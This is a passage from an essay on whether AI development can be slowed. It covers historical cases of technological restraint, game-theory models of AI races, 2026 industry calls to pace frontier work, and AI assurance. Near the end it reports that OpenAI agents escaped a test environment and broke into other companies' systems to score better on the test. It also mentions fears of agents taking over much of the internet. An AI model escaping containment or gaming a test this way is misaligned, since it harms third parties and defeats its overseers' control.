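There is fairly good evidence that inventions appear once the conditions for them are in place. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020.

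These examples show that one inventor's refusal would have achieved little. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had Héroult's aluminium. But no government had banned aluminium smelting or telephones, so the examples aren't evidence of what happens when governments do ban something. They also include only inventions that came promptly, and others did not. Penicillin was slow to arrive even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. As Grace (2022) recounts in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

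The evidence from isolated societies is weaker. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers, after more than ten thousand years without contact with Europe. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo rather than pull carts.

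Regardless of who is right about the llamas, convergence over ten thousand years is a poor guide to what governments can do in thirty. Two societies can both develop bureaucracy but do so a thousand years apart, and a delay of that length to superintelligence would satisfy nearly everyone who wants a ban.

### The argument that regulation only delays

Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the essay's three authors, had made a more cautious case two years earlier in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate. They put the odds of widespread automation and growth on that scale by 2100 at about even, and judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block this.

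Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that regulation looked more feasible than it had a decade before, because training the best models takes computing facilities that are too large to hide easily. But they worried that this would not last. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and the pair had earlier estimated that the requirement in computer vision halved every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations to train would need only about 10²⁴, a thousandth as many, seven and a half years later. A government enforcing a ban would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. The human brain shows that intelligence needs very little energy or data in principle, so they expected enforcement to require more and more surveillance.

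This is a good reason to think that a ban on frontier development gets harder to enforce with time, but not that it would fail at the start. The rate might also fall, because researchers made those gains while they were free to publish and to test ideas on large machines, and a ban would restrict that freedom.

The historical evidence is thin, as Erdil and Besiroglu admit, because few technologies have ever seemed likely to raise output tenfold. Their main example is England, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually abandoned the bans. But England was using the machines as much as it could and wanted to keep them from its rivals, whereas a joint ban would mean agreeing with rivals that nobody should have the technology. The episode should worry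 governments that hope to monopolise AI through export controls at least as much as those that want a joint ban.

Erdil and Besiroglu also found no compelling evidence that governments could have regulated the technologies of the Industrial Revolution enough to slow growth much. But no alliance of governments tried, so we also lack compelling evidence that such an attempt would have failed.

### How often people hold technologies back

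Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, thinks restraint is common. She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value and that people have drastically slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She says the list is a set of guesses and wonders whether some of the weapons on it are useful enough to belong there.

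Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for such cases more systematically. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that states have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. His list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. The candidates include radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a proposed American bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

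Maas also argues that we undercount such cases. People remember the weapons that states built, but projects that officials quietly cancelled are barely recorded, if at all. People then assume that the cancelled technologies would never have worked. His argument is reasonable, but it makes the evidence harder to use, because some of them really would not have worked, and a long list of abandoned projects is bound to include many that nobody much wanted. Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. For example, a technology is easier to abandon if it earns nothing until it is finished, but AI earns money at every stage.

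### Six cases

Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power is a poor test of restraint, because coal, oil and gas can do the same job. But countries gave up large sums by restricting it, even with coal available. AI Impacts notes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that Italy banned nuclear power and that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. In a table of similar cases, AI Impacts estimates that the countries concerned gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, as well as 1,000 to 10,000 lives.

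The restrictions also held back the technology itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a plant by a steady fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and nuclear power became harder to justify. A ban on using AI might slow its development in the same way, but AI Impacts is unsure by how much, because a developer may be able to improve a model without releasing it.

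*Ozone-depleting chemicals* are a more awkward case for Barnett and colleagues. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and within five years they strengthened this to a complete ban. By 2010 the world had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

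Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, tells Grist (2011) that the usual explanation, that good substitutes already existed, is wrong. The main manufacturers had concluded that alternatives would cost at least twice as much and take ten years of research.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best replacements for CFCs. She compared these counts with those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the 14 molecules before 1987, and the number was not rising. She estimates that the treaty then increased patents by 400% and articles by 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a different statistical method. Patents climbed gradually after governments signed, whereas companies that had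 been hiding finished substitutes should have rushed to patent them immediately. DuPont, which made about half of American CFCs, spent $500 million on substitutes over the next few years, MIT Technology Review reports.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made the treaty easier to agree on. Both accounts can be partly right, because CFCs had many uses. A pump could replace the gas in a spray can at almost no cost, and the United States had banned CFC aerosols by 1978. Refrigeration needed new chemicals, and companies developed most of those after 1987, although chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades.

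Some producers cheated, and emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose between 2014 and 2017. Scientists traced about half of the illegal pollution to eastern China. Science News reports that emissions had fallen back to their earlier level by 2019. The American agency NOAA (2026) says the ozone layer's recovery is still on track, although weather made this year's ozone losses worse.

*Encryption* is the best example for the view that very useful technologies cannot be held back. Barnett and colleagues write that the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for the government, and that these efforts collapsed within five years. Some details differ from this account. The best-known target, the programmer Phil Zimmermann, faced a three-year criminal investigation but no charges. The government announced the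 Clipper chip in 1993 and had abandoned it by 1996, but the main export controls lasted until 2000, and in the meantime American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption in some ordinary products, but they did not keep it from anyone determined to have it, because people could copy the software for free.

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test because nothing else is as destructive, and they stress that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Nine countries have them, but Maas counts more than thirty programmes that states undertook or considered, and most of those states gave up. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough to destroy many cities.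 Several countries that could easily build a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, rely instead on alliances with the United States, a kind of substitute that governments created.

Most states have also given up *biological weapons*. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons everywhere but provided for no inspections. The temptation to keep them was probably smaller than it looks, because they are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous programme for about two decades.

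Barnett and colleagues concede that human reproductive cloning looks like a counterexample. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has since shown that they have cloned a person. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning even though they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a cloned genius takes decades to grow up, so thirty years without clones proves little. A simpler objection is that cloning is dangerous for the mother and the child and few people want it, so it is weak evidence about technologies that people do want.

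| Technology | Size and speed of benefit | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Large, over decades | Coal, oil, gas, later wind and solar | Easy | Few | Some countries banned or slowed it, others kept building |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, immediate | Cheap for sprays, others developed after the treaty | Fairly easy, from air samples | A few large companies | Almost eliminated |
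| 1990s encryption | Large, immediate | Nothing as secure | Hard | Anyone with a copy | Controls delayed its spread, then collapsed |
| Nuclear weapons | Huge military advantage, immediate | An ally's protection | Fairly easy, because of large plants and tests | Few | Nine states have them, most programmes ended |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Potentially many | Most states abstain, the Soviet Union cheated |
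| Human cloning | Small or very slow | Other fertility treatments | Hard before a birth | Potentially many clinics | No confirmed case |

Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. But nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than encryption, when they should have spread faster if only the size of the benefit mattered. The most likely reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can produce, whereas a student could copy encryption software onto a disk.

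A finished AI model is a file that people can copy, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which only a few companies can afford. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, a problem that inspectors of nuclear plants do not have.

### Preventing, delaying, limiting and redirecting

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments cannot make everyone forgo a very useful technology entirely. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

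*Preventing* a technology means that nobody ever builds it. Human cloning is the only one of the six cases that may qualify, and it is too early to be sure. *Delaying* a technology means that it arrives later, as strong encryption did in exported browsers. *Limiting its spread* means that some people have it and others don't, as is roughly the case with nuclear weapons. *Redirecting* effort means that people get much the same benefit another way, as when refrigerators switched to different chemicals after 1987.

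Limiting the spread of superintelligence might not help much. AI Impacts points out that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a policy as successful as nuclear non-proliferation, which has limited nuclear weapons to nine countries, would still be a failure, because it would allow nine superintelligences.

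A pause promises only a delay, but Grace argues that even a year or two would be valuable because it would allow more safety research and give public opinion and relations between states a chance to change. She suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. But she acknowledges that safety research may go better when researchers have more advanced systems to study, in which case it might be wiser to save the delay for later.

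### Whether anyone can apply the test in advance

Barnett and colleagues conclude from history that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology built early must have offered a decisive advantage and that any technology never built must not have.

He is right that the essay applies the rule to outcomes that were already known. But someone could apply it beforehand by estimating how large the advantage would be and how good the alternatives were. In the 1990s, a person who saw that online shopping would need strong encryption could have predicted that the export controls would fail. The slow payoff from cloning was as obvious in 1997 as it is now, so the rule would have predicted both outcomes correctly.

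Nuclear weapons spread less than their military advantage alone would suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, which was a sensible forecast based on that advantage but much too high. States can become better at coordinating. In 1945 there was no international inspectorate for nuclear plants and no treaty against spreading the bomb, and by 1970 there were both. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs down to the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, but the ability of states to coordinate isn't fixed like the shape of a valley.

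CFCs never offered an overwhelming advantage, so their disappearance does not refute the rule, but it does show how uncertain a judgement of "no substitute" can be. In 1986 a refrigerator manufacturer could have honestly said that CFCs had no good replacement, partly because nobody yet had a strong reason to pay for one.

Applying the rule to AI means guessing how large its advantage is and what the alternatives are. Few executives have noticed any effect of AI on their firm's productivity, which suggests that existing systems do not yet give the average business an overwhelming advantage. Superintelligence would presumably offer far more, but only to someone who could control it. Grace argues that a system that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, so no deep economic force is pulling anyone to build it. This is a good reply to the claim that incentives make superintelligence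 inevitable, but only if developers can see the danger, because a developer who wrongly thinks the system is safe has as much incentive to build it as one who is right.

### Less general AI as a substitute

Barnett and colleagues compare giving a worker a better vacuum cleaner to clean rooms with building a robot that does the whole job. The worker has to be in the room, but a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that in almost every job, tools for human workers will lose to full automation in the long run.

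Drago hopes for AI that is just as transformative without replacing people. He wants developers to concentrate on systems that help people with tasks, and on systems that are superhuman in only one field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His model is renewable energy, where governments and investors who worried about coal and oil funded solar and wind power for years before either could compete on price, as both now can. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that is developing AI models to act for individual users. Part of his evidence is out of date. He argued in 2025 that AI tools were more useful than AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, but agents were clumsy then and have improved greatly since.

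Whether less general AI can replace superintelligence depends on what people want superintelligence for. Specialised systems might be nearly as good for discovering medicines, and Grace thinks that narrow AI could do a lot for health and long life. But they would be a poor substitute if a military commander wants to outthink an enemy, or a company wants to do without employees. Existing general-purpose models might also substitute for superintelligence, at least for the many businesses that find the cheaper ones good enough.

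Even an imperfect substitute can make a ban easier to keep. A company's temptation to break the ban depends on how much more valuable the forbidden system is than the best legal one. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a company and the best legal system is worth 70. Ignoring the risk of punishment, the company would gain 30 by cheating. If developers improve the legal system until it is worth 90, that gain falls to 10.

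Relying on this has two problems. First, superintelligence might be worth 10,000 rather than 100, in which case no improvement to permitted AI systems would make much difference. Second, better permitted systems could make the forbidden one easier to build, particularly if they are good at AI research, whereas solar panels never made coal easier to mine.

### "Someone else will build it"

Barnett and colleagues conclude that developers can only speed up full automation or wait for others to start it. Many people who work on AI similarly reason that someone else will build it if they don't, so they may as well build it themselves.

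An engineer's decision to join a company like Mechanize makes no difference only if somebody else would do the same work just as soon and just as carefully. Her joining must also not push competitors to hurry, and she must have nothing better to do with her talents, such as making AI safer or campaigning for a rule that would stop everyone. It is unlikely that all of this is true. Drago mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars, and companies do not usually pay that much for people they can easily replace.

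Barnett and colleagues seem to believe that engineers can make a difference, because their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join them and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this invitation undermines their claim of inevitability. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can consistently believe that an event is certain but its date is not. But if engineers can change the date, the case for joining depends on whether it is better for the event to happen sooner.

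The essay spends only a few paragraphs on that question. It predicts enormous wealth and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If that is right, people will die during each year of delay whom those cures could have saved, which is a serious reason to hurry. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, accepts this but argues that speed increases every risk of the transition by leaving society less time to prepare. It adds that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. For example, Canada and India both became independent of Britain, but hundreds of thousands of people died when India did.

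Suppose the engineer's employer brings very powerful AI forward by six months, and each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The company then adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and the world gets its cures six months earlier. People can reasonably disagree about whether the earlier cures justify the added risk, but the fact that someone would have built the AI eventually does not settle the question.

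The argument is even weaker as advice to a government, because a law can change other people's plans, while an engineer has to accept them. If a ban binds every company in a country, the competitor who would have done the work instead may not do it either. Companies and states that the law does not reach could still do it.

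## Whether competition forces companies and states to continue

Step 2 of the argument is that whoever abstains from AI loses to rivals. On this view, Anthropic has to keep going because OpenAI will, and the United States has to keep going because China will. If so, a company can be right to take part in a race that it thinks is dangerous and wishes would stop. Whether taking part is right depends on how dangerous the race is and how bad it would be to lose.

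### Two kinds of race

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing lets it win if the rival holds back and avoid losing if the rival races too. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own. To stop the race, something has to change the payoffs, such as a law that penalises racing.

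In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, though either could leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter waits for the stag if he trusts the other to stay, and otherwise goes after a hare. Waiting together and hunting hares separately can both last, so the hunters mainly need confidence in each other.

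Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argued in March 2026 that this framing can make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country alone races, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival alone races, it is 60%. If neither races, it is 10%.

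You have a strong reason to race if your rival races, since winning is safer and more pleasant for you than losing. But if your rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which victory may not justify.

### Putting numbers on the example

Carlsmith gives the risks but does not say how much each side values winning, so the following values are invented. Your victory is worth 1 to you, the rival's victory is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. If both sides hold back, the outcome is halfway between the two victories, worth (1 + v)/2. If both sides race, each wins half the time, with the same risk as if the winner had raced alone.

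| What happens | Expected value to you | If v = 0 | If v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You alone race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither races | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45(1 + v) | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Both race | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4v = 0.25 + 0.2v | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The rival alone races | 0.4v | 0 | 0.20 |

Suppose first that v = 0, so you consider a rival's victory as bad as extinction. Racing gets you 0.50 rather than 0.45 if the rival holds back, and 0.25 rather than 0 if the rival races. If the rival sees things the same way, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

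When v = 0.5, the game is a stag hunt. Racing is still the better reply to racing, by 0.35 to 0.20, but if the rival holds back, you get 0.675 by holding back too and only 0.50 by racing.

The change comes at v = 1/9, or about 0.11, where 0.45(1 + v) equals 0.5. A country only has to think that life under its rival's order would be more than a ninth as good as life under its own. Most people who fear Chinese or American dominance probably think it would be, if the alternative is that everyone dies.

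This low threshold depends on Carlsmith's high risk figures. If racing alone carried a 10% risk of extinction and mutual restraint a 2% risk, a government would do better to match its rival's restraint only if v exceeded about 0.84. A government that puts the danger at that level and strongly dislikes its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about whether competition forces anyone to race is therefore about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

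Even in a stag hunt, holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is likely enough to hold back too. You would have to put that chance at 46% or more with v = 0.5, and at about 84% or more with v = 0.2. Carlsmith warns that pessimism about the rival can therefore be self-fulfilling.

He also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that it is more dangerous for both sides to race than for one to, because either side's system might go wrong. With v = 0.5, holding back becomes the better choice even against a racing rival if the risk of extinction when both race is above about 73%. That threshold is so high that few governments are likely to be persuaded.

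### When one side sees little danger

So far both sides have agreed about the risk. Now suppose one of them thinks there is no risk of extinction, and again let v = 0.5. If the other side holds back, it expects 1 from racing and 0.75 from holding back too. If the other side races, it expects 0.75 from racing too and 0.5 from holding back. It will therefore race whatever the other side does. It also expects 0.75 whether both race or both hold back, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement, and if it loses anything by delay, it will prefer that both race.

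Carlsmith points out that this differs from both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and he considers it worse than either. The worried side knows that its rival will race, so it races too, because racing gives it 0.35 rather than 0.20. One unworried country is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

The unworried side doesn't want an agreement, so better inspectors would not solve this. That side would have to change its mind about the danger, perhaps after an accident.

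### The case that restraint is punished

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes the opposing case, that a developer who holds back alone will suffer for it. He applies five conditions to AI:

1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each either holds back or advances, and advancing harms the others.
3. Advancing pays better whatever the others do.
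4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all advanced.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

He proves that if each developer always does better by advancing, even though all would prefer joint restraint, the only equilibrium is for all of them to advance. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone. His argument that advancing is always better is informal. A developer that advances while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while its rivals advance may be driven out of it. He cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, created a capped-profit company in 2019, and removed the obstacles to raising more money when it became a public benefit corporation in 2025. He reads this as a sign that even a developer founded to be careful needs vast capital to keep up.

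The OpenAI example is good evidence that a company which wants to stay at the frontier has to raise money like its rivals. To show that developers would all prefer joint restraint, Dasdan stresses that the winner of a race faces the same risk of extinction as the losers. This creates a tension in the wider argument, because the same risk should also make racing alone less attractive. Both conditions can hold together, but with Carlsmith's risks only if v is below 1/9.

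Dasdan accepts that the question is open. He notes that other researchers regard the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust, and that in one formal model it is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and a stag hunt for others. He also ranks AI as harder to govern than nuclear weapons or climate change, but he assigned the underlying grades himself.

In an older model, too, a dilemma arises only at middling levels of risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models teams competing for a large prize over many rounds. A team can take safety precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and go faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well.

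Suppose skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, teams choose safety voluntarily. Between 33% and 78%, they skip precautions even though they would all do better if they all took them. Below 33%, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk, so requiring precautions only slows useful work. But in this model a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If it could kill everybody, the risk would be worth taking only at much lower probabilities of disaster, and a wider range of risks would call for regulation.

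Even a true prisoner's dilemma does not always end in a race if the sides meet repeatedly. Dasdan works out when two sides will keep a pact under which both go back to racing for good as soon as one of them catches the other cheating. Let G be what a side gains by cheating once, L what it loses in each later round if the pact collapses, ψ the chance that the other side notices, and δ how much it values each round relative to the one before. The pact holds if

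(1 − δ)G ≤ δψL.

In the table with v = 0, G is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 and L is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Detection does not have to be perfect, because a side that values each round half as much as the one before will keep the pact if cheating has at least a 25% chance of discovery.

But conditional cooperation works only if there is a next round. Developers who release a slightly stronger model every few months are in something like a repeated game. A country that could secretly build superintelligence in one step and then dominate everyone would not care if its rival stopped cooperating. Han and colleagues also tried a strategy of starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move. It made no difference, probably because retaliation cannot take back a prize already won.

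### What AI companies and their staff asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later, including senior executives such as Amodei.

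The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. Their main point about competition, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they want the ability to brake if necessary, and adds that they disagree among themselves. OpenAI's statement put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

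A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models, Axios reports. So a leading company can stop alone, at least briefly, when it is alarmed enough, though this is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its competitive position.

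In early September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to coordinate. They wrote in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet.

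He also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so he thought extra time would have been of little use. He now believes that a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

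Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed with Anthropic's CEO the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed him.

### A joint slowdown or protection from rivals

The heads of four leading developers had now said they wanted everyone to go slower. One would expect them to say this in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each side wants the other to slow down. With v = 0.5, a country that has already decided to race gets 0.50 if it can persuade its rival to hold back and 0.35 if it can't. Either side gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown, whatever it intends to do.

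Musk's record is a reason for caution about predicting what people will do from their support for a pause. He signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and within four months he had announced xAI. This may not have been hypocrisy, since in a stag hunt even someone who would prefer that everyone pause will race if he sees the others racing.

There is fairly good evidence that Amodei wants protection from rivals. He writes that a coordinated approach would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He also wants to keep export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's) but said that Anthropic had never sought a ban on models that anyone can download. Export controls and a crackdown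 on distillation would slow Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic.

But Amodei goes further than he would need to if Anthropic wanted only protection. He also asks for limits that would bind Anthropic, and he has let in outsiders who can report on it. This gives rivals some of the information they would need to trust a joint slowdown. Anthropic loses some secrecy by doing this, but it doesn't slow down much.

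Amodei most likely wants both to make the race safer and to keep Anthropic near the front. A company in that position has little reason to choose between these goals, because a slowdown that binds everyone equally serves both. A harder test of its motives would be whether it supported a limit that let weaker competitors catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation, and OpenAI has proposed limits of its own, but both companies would be helping to design rules for a race in which they are already ahead.

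Dasdan says a voluntary pause would count against his view if it lasted at least twelve months, included the major developers, and could be verified by others. Nothing close to that happened in 2026. The companies' behaviour fits his prediction that voluntary restraint will fail without a change in incentives, but it doesn't show what they would do if a law bound all of them.

### Rivalry inside one country

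A national law can keep competition between OpenAI and Anthropic from forcing either to continue, because it can bind both. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies won't solve on their own, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to demonstrate safety at least as thoroughly as the operator of a nuclear plant.

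The table shows roughly how severe the law would have to be. Suppose two companies see the race as a prisoner's dilemma with v = 0. A company that expects its rival to obey the law gains only 0.05 by racing, so an expected penalty just above 0.05 is enough to deter it. If it expects its rival to race, it gains 0.25, and the penalty has to be five times as large. A law that companies expect the government to enforce against everyone can therefore be much milder than one they expect others to ignore.

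Companies may also be unable to slow down together without government help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Companies therefore have a practical reason for their appeals to Washington, even if they also pass on responsibility by making them.

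The United States has not passed such a law. After the September call, President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

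The accord may make companies more careful, but a voluntary promise to accept audits doesn't remove the advantage of moving faster than a rival. That could change if the government made the promise binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. All six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) are American, so rivalry among them is no reason to think a national rule would fail.

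### Rivalry between states

No government can bind both the United States and China, so a limit on American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. Dasdan thinks this problem is worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI could bring economic as well as military advantage. Even if two countries' armies agreed to hold back on AI, their businesses would still have reason to continue developing it.

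But a country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If American developers were eight months ahead, for example, a national law could delay them by several months before a Chinese company caught up. The delay might last longer if Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, as Amodei's demand for a crackdown suggests, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. The lead is not large, however, and American companies and officials worry that Chinese models are closing the gap. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

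The US and Chinese governments have at least discussed the dangers. In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an admiring article from a think tank allied with Trump. When Xi visited in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But at the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

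It is hard to tell which game these governments are playing. Trump's remark about exaggerated concerns suggests that he is close to the player who sees little danger and would refuse even a treaty that everyone kept. But a player who saw no danger at all would have no use for a hotline. China has taken part in the talks, but neither talks nor a hotline requires Chinese developers to slow down, so they are weak evidence of whether China would hold back if the United States did.

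Each government also watches what the other says. With v = 0.5, restraint would make sense for China only if it saw at least about an even chance of American restraint, and an American president who publicly turns down cooperation makes that chance look smaller.

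## What assurance can and cannot show about an AI system

Step 5 of the argument is that governments should choose assurance over a ban. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much anyone can find out about an AI system before people rely on it. Engineers can now get a mathematical proof for some ordinary software, but they have to settle for informed judgement about the most capable AI models.

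### Checking a medical triage assistant

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them to go to hospital now, see a doctor today or book a routine appointment. A chain of clinics wants it to take over from the nurses who answer the phone. With invented figures, assurance would go roughly as follows:

1. The company states its claim and the setting. For English-speaking adults who contact these clinics, the assistant misses no more emergencies than the nurses do.
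2. It identifies the hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. The assistant could tell someone having a heart attack to book a routine appointment, swamp the hospital with false alarms, or break down on a busy night.
3. It gathers evidence by running the assistant on the records of 10,000 past patients, 500 of whom turned out to have an emergency. The assistant misses 5 of the 500. The nurses had missed 10.
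4. It argues from the evidence to the claim, which includes explaining why old records are a good guide to future patients.
5. Someone independent challenges the argument. An outside doctor and a statistician look for patients and situations that the company overlooked.
6. The clinics' medical director decides whether to approve the assistant, refuse it, or approve it on condition that a nurse reviews every "routine" answer.
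7. The clinics review the decision after changes. If the company installs a new model, the old evidence may no longer apply.

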